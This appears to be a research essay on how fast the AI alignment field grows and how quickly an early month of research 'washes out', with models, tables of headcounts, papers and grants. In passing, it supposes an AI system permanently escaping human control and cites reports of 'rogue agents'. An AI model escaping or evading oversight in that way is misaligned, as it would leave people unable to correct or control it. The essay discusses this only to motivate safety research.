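# Growth of the AI Alignment Field and How Long Early Research Speed-Ups Last

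## What does it mean for a research speed-up to wash out?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under human control. The field is young, and its funders and researchers often ask what they gain by finishing a piece of work sooner. A speed-up *washes out* when later work grows so large that the early gain makes almost no difference to where the field ends up. Suppose a team finishes in March what would otherwise have taken until April, which puts the field a month ahead. A few years later, the field may employ many times as many people, and what once took everyone a month may take them a day or two.

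Philosophers also use "washing out" in a different sense. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, applies it to the distant effects of an action, which may not matter to a decision because they are so hard to predict. A research speed-up can wash out through growth of the field, shrinking from a month to a day, even if everyone can foresee exactly what will happen to it.

### The deadline

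How much of a gain is left depends on when one measures it. For alignment, what matters is the gain left at the *deadline*, after which further alignment work can no longer affect the outcome one cares about. For example, if a company builds a system that permanently escapes human control, a method that would have prevented the escape is no use if it is found a month later.

People expect a deadline because AI is improving fast and the methods for controlling it may not keep up. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, warns that methods which work on today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told reporters that alignment was progressing too slowly for the pace of AI development, according to Computer Weekly.

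Some forecasters think the critical period is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team if it could have only one of them. They also think that companies are not on track to align such a system. However, experts differ widely on how likely AI is to escape anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards*. The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher also need not be the deadline, since people and AI systems might continue to do useful alignment work for some time afterwards. It therefore makes sense to try several dates, because the answer can change a lot depending on which is used.

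### Counting the work

One person working full time for a year does one full-time-equivalent (FTE) researcher-year of work, and so do two people working half time. *Effort* is the amount of alignment work done per year, in these units. *Total effort* is all the alignment work from the field's start to the deadline, including future work.

A field grows *exponentially* when it grows by the same percentage each year, so the number of people it adds keeps rising. Its *doubling time* is how long it takes to become twice as large. This is a little over seven years at 10% annual growth, two years at 41%, and one year at 100%. When a field doubles every year, researchers do more work each year than in all the earlier years combined, which is why a speed-up can wash out so fast.

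Research also has *diminishing returns*, meaning that an extra year of work tends to achieve less when it adds to a larger total. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes this with a model in which each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The model takes this form because nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or more, so the answer is about as likely to turn up in one doubling as in the next. If that is roughly right, one more researcher-year helps about a tenth as much when the total is 1,000 as when it is 100.

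The relevant total is all the work the field will do before a solution is needed, including the work it has already done. Someone who joins a tiny field today may still contribute only a tiny share of that total if the field will be enormous by then.

### Three things an extra month can do

Suppose a field starts with 100 full-time researchers and doubles every year. To keep the sums easy, assume that new people all arrive at the start of each year. The field does 100 researcher-years of work in its first year, 200 in its second, and 400, 800 and 1,600 in the next three. If the deadline falls at the end of the fifth year, total effort is 3,100 researcher-years.

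One extra month of work by the field's 100 people in its first year would add about 8.3 researcher-years. The value of that extra month at the deadline depends on what else it changes.

The speed-up may be a *one-off addition*, which changes nothing else. Suppose a donor pays for temporary staff who do their 8.3 researcher-years of work and leave, and later hiring carries on as before. By the fifth year the field has 1,600 people, who do 8.3 researcher-years of work in just under two days, so the field reaches its 3,100 researcher-years just under two days early. The *surviving fraction* is the part of the original month that remains at the deadline. Here it is one sixteenth, because the field has become sixteen times as large.

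The extra month may instead bring all later effort forward. Suppose the field can attract its second hundred people only once it has 100 researcher-years of results to show them. The extra work gets it there after eleven months instead of twelve, and every later intake also comes a month early. At the deadline the field is still a month ahead, which by then amounts to about 267 more researcher-years of work than it would otherwise have done, nearly all of it done by other people.

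*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a similar example. A movement of 10,000 people is gaining ten members a day, and somebody recruits ten more who would not otherwise have joined. This puts the movement a day ahead only if background awareness of it also advances by a day. Awareness usually advances a little less than that, so counting new members alone probably overstates the gain.

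Third, the extra month could make the field grow faster from then on. For example, the temporary staff might set up a training course that keeps running and shortens the doubling time from twelve months to eleven. The lead would then widen with every doubling, reaching about four months after five years.

| What the extra month does | Total effort after five years (researcher-years) | Lead at that point |
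|---|---|---|
| No extra month | 3,100 | none |
| Adds work once | 3,108 | 2 days |
| Brings later growth forward by a month | 3,367 | 1 month |
| Cuts the doubling time to 11 months | 4,183 | 4 months |

So the same 8.3 researcher-years can leave the field two days or four months ahead. Real fields hire throughout the year, which would change these figures somewhat but not their order.

On a rising curve of total effort, a one-off addition raises the later part by a fixed height, earlier growth shifts the curve to the left, and faster growth compresses it horizontally. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, draws the same distinctions for the value of humanity's whole future over time, and calls the three changes a gain, an advancement and a speed-up. Ord's "speed-up" is narrower than the ordinary term "research speed-up", which can mean any of the three.

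Ord also warns about the most attractive of the three, faster growth. If somebody else would have produced it later, producing it now only brings it forward. Farming, for instance, arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably didn't change the long-run pace of history. Similarly, if another group would have set up a training course a year later, the founders have brought the field's faster growth forward by a year, which is valuable but much less so than a permanent change. Few single contributions probably raise the growth rate permanently.

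All of this assumes a fixed deadline. Ord separately considers the case where the end date moves along with everything else. That case is a real concern for alignment, because some alignment research also helps companies build more capable AI. In the example, moving the deadline one month earlier loses a month of work by 1,600 people, or about 133 researcher-years, which is sixteen times what the one-off addition contributed. Even the second kind of contribution, which makes all later growth happen a month earlier, then only breaks even.

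### Washing out and replacement

A contribution can also lose its effect because someone else would have made it anyway. This is *replacement*, and people easily confuse it with washing out. In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, Wentworth (2024) says that a discovery probably made little difference if someone else would have worked it out shortly afterwards, and asks readers of the forum LessWrong for discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

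The replies to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* show how much cases vary. One reader said the structure of DNA does not qualify as highly counterfactual, since by Watson and Crick's own account their rivals were only months, or perhaps a year, behind. Another named the vulcanisation of rubber, which Charles Goodyear worked on for decades while nobody else was pursuing it. These are forum readers' judgements, not careful histories, and any single case is hard to be sure about because we can't observe what would have happened without the discoverer.

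A research speed-up washes out when its contribution is small compared with everything else the field will do. This differs from replacement, where other people would have done the same work anyway, and either can happen without the other.

Suppose the 8.3 researcher-years in the example went into a proof that nobody else would ever have attempted. There is no replacement at all. The work is still under 0.3% of the total by the end of the fifth year, and if it is about as useful as other work, hour for hour, it has washed out. (If everything later depends on that one proof, counting hours is the wrong way to value it.)

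Now suppose that the field stays at 100 people forever. A month of its work is then always the same amount of work, so nothing washes out. But if a second team would have found the same result half a year later, after that half-year the field knows only what it would have known anyway. The only remaining gain is the second team's time, which it can spend on something else. The field has lost nothing if that team would have needed the full 8.3 researcher-years, but if better tools would have let it finish in one, the field keeps only that one and has in effect wasted the other 7.3.

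A speed-up can last even when somebody else would soon have done the same work. A reader of the same post imagined a science with one important discovery a year, each depending on the one before. If someone makes the 2025 discovery in 2024, all the later discoveries also come a year earlier, even though somebody else would have made the 2025 discovery within twelve months.

Both effects can also apply to the same piece of work. In the earlier example of a field that doubles every year, the first team might spend 8.3 researcher-years on a result that others would later have reached in one. That work saves one researcher-year, an amount the whole field completes in about five and a half hours by the fifth year.

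### Does early work count most or least?

Many people feel that early work must count most, because so few people are doing it. In a field of 100, one more person is 1% of the workforce, and there are obvious problems that nobody has worked on. If dangerous AI comes soon, only the people already working on alignment can do anything about it, so their share of total effort will be large. Early researchers may also bring in others. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord suggested that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of labour later.

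Early work can also seem to count least, because most of the work is still to come. At the end of its first year, the field in the example has done about 3% of the work it will do by the deadline, and the people who do the other 97% will have a much better idea of what the dangerous systems look like. Ord also writes that specific research done now could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. It may address the wrong risk, someone might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easier. Ord could hold both views because they concern different kinds of work.

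One extra researcher in the first year of the example adds 1% to total effort if the deadline comes at the end of that year, but only about 0.03% if it comes four years later. On the simple model of diminishing returns, an extra researcher in the fifth year adds exactly as much to that later total, even though the field has grown from 100 researchers to 1,600. A small field is therefore not enough to make early work more valuable than later work. There has to be some further reason, such as a deadline that may come soon or an effect on who joins later.

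The case for discounting early work has a weakness too, because it depends on later researchers joining the field regardless of what anyone does now. In the example, the field has 1,500 more people in its fifth year than in its first. If many of them joined because of what the first hundred did, some of the credit for the newcomers' work belongs to the first hundred.

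## How quickly does growth shrink an early month's share of total effort?

For now, we assume that an early month of work is a one-off addition that brings nobody new into the field. Cotton-Barratt doubted this assumption but found it a useful starting point.

### The share and the surviving fraction

Let E be the field's current effort, measured in full-time researchers, and let g be its annual growth rate, expressed as a continuous rate to simplify the algebra. Growth of 21% a year means g = ln 1.21, or about 0.19, and doubling every year means g = ln 2, or about 0.69. After T years, effort is E × e^(gT), where e is about 2.718.

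Total effort also includes everything the field did before today. If the field has always grown at the same rate, its total has grown at that rate too. Effort is what the total gains each year, so effort equals g times the total, and the total equals effort divided by g. At the deadline this gives:

total effort = (E/g) × e^(gT)

One month of today's effort is E/12. As a share of the total, it is:

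share = (g/12) × e^(−gT)

E cancels out, so a month's work by the whole field is the same share of the total whether the field has 100 people or 10,000.

The surviving fraction is e^(−gT). At the deadline the field works e^(gT) times as fast as it does today, so work that takes a month today will take e^(−gT) of a month then.

| Growth per year | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
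| 21% | 0.83 (25 days) | 0.68 (21 days) | 0.39 (12 days) | 0.15 (4.5 days) |
| 100% | 0.50 (15 days) | 0.25 (7.6 days) | 0.031 (23 hours) | 0.0010 (43 minutes) |
| 150% | 0.40 (12 days) | 0.16 (4.9 days) | 0.010 (7.5 hours) | 0.0001 (5 minutes) |

The first row uses a recent estimate for technical safety researchers, which Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, cites. At that rate a lead halves about every 3.6 years, so a good part of it is still there after five. If the field doubles every year, a month is down to about a day after five years. (The earlier example left nearly two days, because everyone arrived at the start of the year and the field stayed at 1,600 people until the deadline. With hiring spread through the year, it reaches 3,200.)

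The table counts all researcher-years equally, although newcomers usually get less done. Hazem assumes that a new graduate produces 30% of the average researcher's output for the first two years. This lower output doesn't affect an early month's share while growth is steady, because the mix of new and experienced people stays the same. If growth speeds up, the proportion of newcomers rises and effort grows more slowly than headcount, so an early month's share shrinks a little less than headcount alone would suggest.

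Someone who is unsure how fast the field will grow should average the surviving fractions, not the growth rates. Suppose growth over the next five years is equally likely to be 21% or 100% a year. The average surviving fraction is 0.21, or about six days of the month. Averaging the growth rates instead gives 60.5% a year, which implies a surviving fraction of only 0.09. This method obscures the fact that the slow-growth case accounts for nearly all the expected value of the early month. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about total effort, where the quantity to average is one divided by the total.

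### Why faster growth can raise the share

The surviving fraction always falls as growth gets faster, but the share rises with g until g = 1/T and then falls. This is because g appears in the share both as a multiplier and in the exponent, and the multiplier has the larger effect at low growth rates.

Take three fields that each have 100 researchers today and face a deadline in five years.

| Growth per year | Past work (researcher-years) | Work still to come | Month's share of the total |
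|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,050 | 566 | 0.32% |
| 21% | 525 | 836 | 0.61% |
| 100% | 144 | 4,472 | 0.18% |

The slow-growing field must have existed for a long time to reach 100 people, so it has already done a lot of work, and one more month adds little. The field that doubles every year has done little work so far, but it will do so much later that a month is again a small share of the total. The share is largest at growth rates between these two. With five years to go, it peaks at g = 0.2, or growth of about 22% a year, which happens to be very close to the 21% estimate. With ten years to go, it peaks at about 10.5% a year, and with two years, at about 65%.

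A funder who speeds up a slow-growing field can only reduce an early month's share of total effort, because past work is fixed and faster growth adds to the total. Comparing the three fields doesn't show the effect of speeding one up, since they also have different pasts.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that all the safety and alignment work so far adds up to about 10,000 person-years. That is the midpoint of a range of 3,600 to 27,000, the widest range of answers when several AI models were asked for an estimate. If the field reached that total by growing 20% a year, it now has about 1,800 full-time researchers, who do about 150 person-years of work in a month. This month's work will be 0.79% of all the work done by five years from now if the field stops growing today, 0.61% if growth stays at 20%, 0.38% if it rises to 50%, and 0.17% if the field doubles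 every year.

The post also points out that raising growth from 20% to 50% increases total effort less than one might hope. At 50%, headcount would rise more than sevenfold in five years, but total effort would be only about four times what it is now, compared with two and a half times at 20%. This is because most of the new people arrive late and have little time to work before the deadline. For the same reason, the faster growth reduces the early month's share by less than half, while it reduces the month's surviving fraction by two thirds.

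### When growth isn't exponential

No field can double every year for long. Ord expects a movement to grow exponentially until it has reached the people easiest to interest, and then to level off. The same two calculations work for any pattern of growth. The surviving fraction is today's effort divided by effort at the deadline. The month's share is a month of today's effort divided by all the work done by the deadline.

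Four hypothetical fields each have 100 people today. The first doubles every year. The second started from nothing a year ago and adds 100 people a year. The third doubles every year for three more years and then stays at 800. The fourth has had 100 people for ten years and jumps to 1,000 four years from now, perhaps because a government sets up a large programme.

| Growth | Left of the month after 5 years | After 10 years | Share after 5 years | After 10 years |
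|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 23 hours | 43 minutes | 0.18% | 0.006% |
| Adds 100 people a year | 5.1 days | 2.8 days | 0.46% | 0.14% |
| Doubles to 800, then flat | 3.8 days | 3.8 days | 0.30% | 0.12% |
| Jumps to 1,000 in year 4 | 3.0 days | 3.0 days | 0.35% | 0.11% |

The first two fields both grow from 100 people to 200 in the coming year, so they would be hard to tell apart from a year of data. After ten years, an early month is worth less than an hour in the field that grows exponentially and almost three days in the other. For a distant deadline, then, it matters a great deal whether growth will stay exponential, and no one can tell that from recent figures.

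Once a field levels off, the surviving fraction stops falling, but the share keeps going down because the work keeps piling up.

The two measures also differ after a sudden jump. If the field grows to 1,000 people just one month before the deadline, the surviving fraction is still one tenth, because the field now works ten times as fast. But the newcomers have time to do only 75 researcher-years of work, so the early month's share is 0.53%, barely below the 0.56% it would have been without them. An early month's effect on the chance of success depends on its share of total effort.

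### Why assume logarithmic returns?

To convert a share of effort into a change in risk, we need to assume how much extra effort helps. The usual assumption is *logarithmic returns*, the rule described earlier that every doubling of total effort helps equally.

Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives the rule. It assumes that the field solves a problem completely once total effort reaches some difficulty D, and not at all before. The essay counts D as unknown if no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, has more than a 30% chance of containing it.

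The simplest way to represent such ignorance is to choose a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y, and to treat every doubling between them as equally likely to contain D. The chance of having solved the problem by the time total effort reaches z is then:

chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

One more researcher-year adds 1/(z × ln(y/x)) to that chance, so its value is proportional to 1/z.

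Historical projects can help suggest a range. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, that all the rocketry up to and including the Apollo moon landings took about 3.5 million, and that alignment probably falls somewhere in between. Suppose, more loosely, that the total for alignment lies anywhere between the 10,000 researcher-years already spent and Apollo's 3.5 million. That range spans about eight and a half doublings, so each has about a 12% chance of containing the solution. If the upper limit should be a hundred times higher, the chance per doubling falls to 6–7%. An error of a factor of 100 in the upper limit therefore changes the result by less than a factor of two, which is a big advantage of the method when nobody knows the limit precisely.

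The result doesn't depend much on the exact shape of the uncertainty either. A Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and a long tail of very hard cases, also makes the value of extra work proportional to 1/z. If the problem may be impossible, one multiplies that value by the chance that it isn't.

The assumption fails when people know something definite about the difficulty. If a solution will need 1,000 researcher-years of routine work as well as an unpredictable breakthrough, the first 1,000 can't solve the problem by themselves. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 researcher-years, much of the probability is near that number. Alignment might have either feature. For example, even after researchers find a good method, they may need years of tedious testing before anyone should rely on it.

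Alignment also consists of many problems. Cotton-Barratt argues in a follow-up essay that returns should still be roughly logarithmic for a whole field if its problems vary widely in difficulty and the harder ones are not generally more or less valuable. A batch of problems that are ten times as hard then takes ten times as much work and yields about the same benefit. The argument assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, and it works less well near the beginning and end of a field.

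Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, finds some evidence for logarithmic returns in other fields, from drug approvals and from the way costs fall as industries gain experience. Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, before rising slightly. Logarithmic returns would produce a fall that large if cumulative research had grown a hundredfold, though stricter regulation could also explain part of the fall.

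Computer chips may fit logarithmic returns better. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, while the research effort behind each doubling has grown nearly twentyfold, according to a study that the OECD cites. Under logarithmic returns, exponentially growing effort should produce this kind of steady progress. But progress looks steady only if each doubling counts as an equal step. Measured by the number of transistors, it has sped up enormously. Alignment has no agreed unit of progress, so nobody can yet run the same test on it.

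### From share to risk

Suppose each doubling of total effort cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. For small shares, the conversion is:

cut in risk = 5 points × share / ln 2

If the field grows 21% a year and the deadline is five years away, one early month of the field's work is 0.61% of total effort, or about 0.9% of a doubling. That month cuts risk by about 0.04 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 2,300. The reduction falls to 0.013 points if the field doubles every year, and to 0.006 points if it grows 150% a year.

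The surviving fraction gives the same result. A field growing at 21% a year doubles its total every 3.6 years, so it cuts risk by about 1.4 points a year, or 0.115 a month. The early month leaves a 12-day lead at the deadline, which lowers risk by 0.04 points at that rate.

This is the value of one *more* month, which is much lower than the average value of the months the field will work anyway. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of total effort adds the same amount of progress but takes twice as much work as the one before. If total effort has grown a thousandfold since work first had any chance of succeeding, the average researcher-year has achieved about seven times as much as one more would. Dividing the field's whole expected achievement by the number of people in it gives an average, which is easy to mistake for the value of additional work.

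Returns may also diminish faster or more slowly than this. To see how much that matters, we can start from the 0.115 points the extra month would be worth if the deadline were today. Over five years at 21% growth, total effort becomes 2.6 times as large.

| How the value of extra work falls | Value of the month at 21% growth (points) | Part of its value left if the field doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
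| Not at all | 0.115 | 100% |
| With the square root of total effort | 0.07 | 18% |
| In proportion to total effort (logarithmic) | 0.04 | 3% |
| With the square of total effort | 0.02 | 0.1% |

The three kinds of diminishing returns give results that differ by a factor of about four at 21% growth, and by a factor of nearly 200 if the field doubles every year. In the faster case, the choice among them matters more than almost anything else in the calculation.

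A model by Cotton-Barratt gives some support to the flatter version. It has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers who know nothing about them and so work on all of them equally. When total effort doubled from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of extra work fell by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 2 expected under logarithmic returns, because researchers moved from solved problems to the remaining ones. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, close to logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt doubts that real fields behave like the 100-problem model, since answering questions usually raises new ones. Alignment researchers also don't seem to be running out of questions.

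### What a small share is worth

The figure of 5 points per doubling is made up. Hazem looked for a measured value and found none. Following a suggestion in a forum discussion, he settled on a cut of 5% *of the existing risk* for each doubling, which is usually much less than 5 points. If the risk is 25%, the first doubling removes 1.25 points, and the field's month at 21% growth is worth about 0.011 points.

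The starting risk matters just as much. Hazem originally used a risk of 0.75% and attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but later corrected the post because the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. With a starting risk of 0.75%, the month is worth only 0.0003 points. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

Even the lowest of these figures can justify a lot of spending. US agencies that set safety rules commonly value a life at $10 million or more, according to *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk*, an economics paper. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its risk by 0.0003 percentage points is worth about $33 to each American, or about $11 billion across 340 million people. Cutting it by 0.04 points is worth about $1.5 trillion. A month's work by 2,000 researchers costs less than $170 million, even at a million dollars per researcher-year.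 These estimates exclude everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born.

They assume that the work helps. In reply to Hazem, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the hard part is making sure one's effect is positive at all, because useless work distracts people and exaggerated results give false hope. Another reader, Michael Dickens, thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development.

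As in the earlier example, extra alignment work can lose its benefit if it also brings the deadline forward. At 21% growth with five years to go, a month of extra work has no net benefit if it moves the deadline 12 days closer.

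## How fast is the alignment field growing?

The surviving fraction depends on how fast alignment effort grows, which nobody measures directly. People have instead counted staff, conference papers and grants, and their growth estimates range from under 20% to more than 200% a year. Most of these counts cover *AI safety*, a wider field that also includes protecting AI systems against attack, testing them for dangerous abilities, and AI policy.

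### People

The 21% estimate in the earlier tables comes from a September 2025 count of AI safety organisations. It lists about 70 technical organisations with roughly 600 FTEs, and 45 policy, governance and advocacy organisations with about 500 FTEs. The compiler found them with an AI search tool, looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and published work, and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety. A curve fitted to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year.

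The same person had counted 400 people in 2022, 300 of them technical. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years means growth of 40% a year, nearly twice the fitted rate.

Two differences explain part of the gap. The 40% includes policy staff, who increased fivefold by these counts, while technical staff only doubled, growing 26% a year. The 21% is an average over fifteen years, and the field grew slowly for the first ten.

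The rest comes from how the compiler made the two counts. The 2025 count gives each organisation its 2025 staff in every year since its founding. For example, it lists MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, at 20 FTEs from 2021 onwards. But according to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), the first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. This method counts new organisations but misses growth within existing ones, so it overstates the field's past size and understates its growth rate.

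The 2022 count, by contrast, was too low because it left out some organisations that already existed. Counting every organisation on the 2025 list that existed by 2022 raises that year's total from 400 FTEs to about 700. The true number was probably between the two, because the higher total is correct only if none of these organisations has grown since. That implies growth of 17% to 40% a year from 2022 to 2025 for all staff, and 15% to 26% for technical staff.

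Growth has also been uneven. On the 2025 list, technical staff grew by about 62% a year from 2020 to 2022 but only 15% a year afterwards. One reader thought the curve seemed to be levelling off. The compiler replied that 2025 wasn't over yet and that very new organisations are hard to find.

Several readers objected that the count is too low. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. They also pointed out that many academics work on safety outside safety organisations, and that the list omits many Chinese groups. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people instead of 30. A third noticed that the compiler's estimates for past years keep rising as missed people turn up, and inferred that the current figure might be 50–100% too low. The list also has errors in the other direction. The Leverhulme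 Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed as having 25 people, but someone there said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

An undercount affects the surviving fraction if the number of people the list misses grows faster than the number it includes, which seems likely for the AI companies. If the list missed half the field in both 2022 and 2025, the growth rate would be the same. The list includes about 90 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees by November 2026 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If 5% of them work on safety, that is 265 people, equal to more than 40% of all the technical staff on the 2025 list.

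Governments have added people in large steps. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have about 135 FTEs on the list, nearly a third of all staff at organisations founded after 2022. A government can set up an institute only once, so projecting this growth forward would be a mistake. The British and American institutes have also struggled to keep their staff, according to Alexander Berger, chief executive of the funder Coefficient Giving, in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

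There is no equally detailed count for 2026. In May, a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) extrapolated to about 1,400 FTEs, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably too low. MATS has commissioned a fuller survey of headcounts and spending, which it planned to publish later in the year. The contractor who gathered the data in the spring found that some people hold posts at several organisations at once, and that some charities devote perhaps a fifth of their effort to AI, so even a better survey will involve a good deal of guesswork.

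### Papers

Papers are easier to count, and they have increased much faster. A 2026 project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. The model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities.

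| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew by 109% a year from 2019 to 2025. Some of this growth is because the conferences accepted about 29% more papers overall each year.

The number of papers probably grew faster than the amount of safety research. The headcount list has more than 130 technical staff in 2019, when the project counted nine papers, and about 620 in 2025, when it counted 744. Even allowing for the inflated early headcounts, researchers can't have become that much more productive. Early researchers probably published mainly on blogs and in preprints, which the project doesn't count, and the field later moved to the big conferences. Many academics who were never on the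 headcount list probably also started writing about safety.

The labels may also be inconsistent over time. The model classifies papers using only the title and abstract, so if authors have learned to describe their work in terms of safety, it may count the same experiment as a safety paper in 2026 and as an ordinary robustness paper in 2019. The boundary with explainable AI and research on false statements is also fuzzy, according to the project's own write-up. The largest categories are interpretability (657 papers), which studies what happens inside AI models, and alignment training (457). Conference papers seem to be a poor guide to what alignment researchers do, since only nine in eight years are about *AI control*, a major topic in the field that tries to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

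Papers with a known safety organisation or funder behind them may be a better comparison with headcount. Their number grew about 63% a year, from five in 2019 to 150 in the incomplete 2026 data. This rate is rough because the starting number is tiny and the search for organisations misses some credits. Over the same period, their share of all safety papers fell from more than half to about 16%. Most of the growth has come from people outside the established field, whom a list of safety organisations leaves out.

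### Compared with AI research as a whole

The number of people building more capable AI has grown at least as fast as the number trying to make it safe. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year, though many of them work in sales, support or administration. The number of machine-learning papers has doubled roughly every two years, or 41% a year. One reader of the 2025 headcount combined such figures and guessed that capabilities research grows by 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety.

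In the conference data, by contrast, safety's share of all papers has risen about 25-fold. Both can be true if many capabilities researchers now write an occasional safety paper and companies publish less of their capabilities work than they used to. We can't tell from either series whether safety is catching up. Growth in capabilities research isn't a term in the surviving-fraction formula, but it can change T by bringing the deadline closer.

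### Money

Grants have grown faster than either staff or papers. A mid-2026 tally of AI safety funders gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Four smaller funders | 16 | 50 |
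| Total | 541 | 1,780 |

The total more than triples in a year, and the first three funders account for over 90% of the increase. Many of the numbers are guesses from public information. Longview's 2026 figure, for instance, is double what it moved in the first half of the year, so an unusually large spring grant would count twice. Some money also appears in two rows because funders give to each other.

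A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, lukeprog, also expects it to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, but the total will probably be somewhat lower unless other donors' money makes up the difference. Berger puts the organisation's total giving for the year at $2 billion, of which about half goes to global health charities, as TNW reports. The remaining $1 billion or so also has to cover other causes, including animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. Much of the AI money pays for policy and public communication instead of alignment research.

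Funders also commit money faster than grantees can spend it. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving promised $160 million in July 2026 to Resolution, a month-old nonprofit, and that Berger called it the funder's biggest technical safety grant so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. The grant took six weeks to arrange, but hiring will take much longer, so counting the full sum in 2026 overstates how much work the money buys that year.

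The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is a more extreme case. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, a year in which it gave away about $41 million, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation has since approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Most of this is for causes other than alignment, such as disease research. OpenAI itself committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, an international research fund, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

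Far more money may be coming from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that its seven founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring, so little of their money can have reached researchers yet.

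These sums depend heavily on share prices. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same founders' pledge at about $38 billion. The pledge has since tripled in value without anyone promising more, and it could lose value as easily. The article also notes that rich founders often put off giving, that some of the money will go to other causes, such as political campaigns or malaria nets, and that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, turns down donations from AI companies and their executives.

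Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American giving, for all causes. If a tenth of this reaches AI safety five years from now, on top of the present $1.8 billion, funding will have grown by about 27% a year. If a quarter does, growth will have averaged about 46% a year. Tripling every year for five years would take annual grants to more than $430 billion, so the jump from 2025 to 2026 can't be typical of the years ahead.

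### How much work does the money buy?

The formula uses the growth of useful work. Staff numbers are the closest measure, but they miss gains in each researcher's productivity. Money can buy some of those gains, but a grant adds no useful work until it is spent.

Grant funding has grown much faster than headcount. The $541 million granted in 2025 was about $490,000 per person working in the field that year. If headcount then grew by 40%, the 2026 grants come to nearly $1.2 million per person. Many of these people work for companies or governments and need no grants, so the true amount per funded person is higher in both years. Salaries have probably not doubled in a year, so the extra money must be paying for other things, such as computing power, or still be unspent.

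Some of the funding is certainly delayed by a shortage of grantmakers. Hazell, who spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants, and saw promising proposals turned down or delayed because no one had time to assess them. According to lukeprog, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when the organisation hires one fewer, that money is usually delayed by another year.

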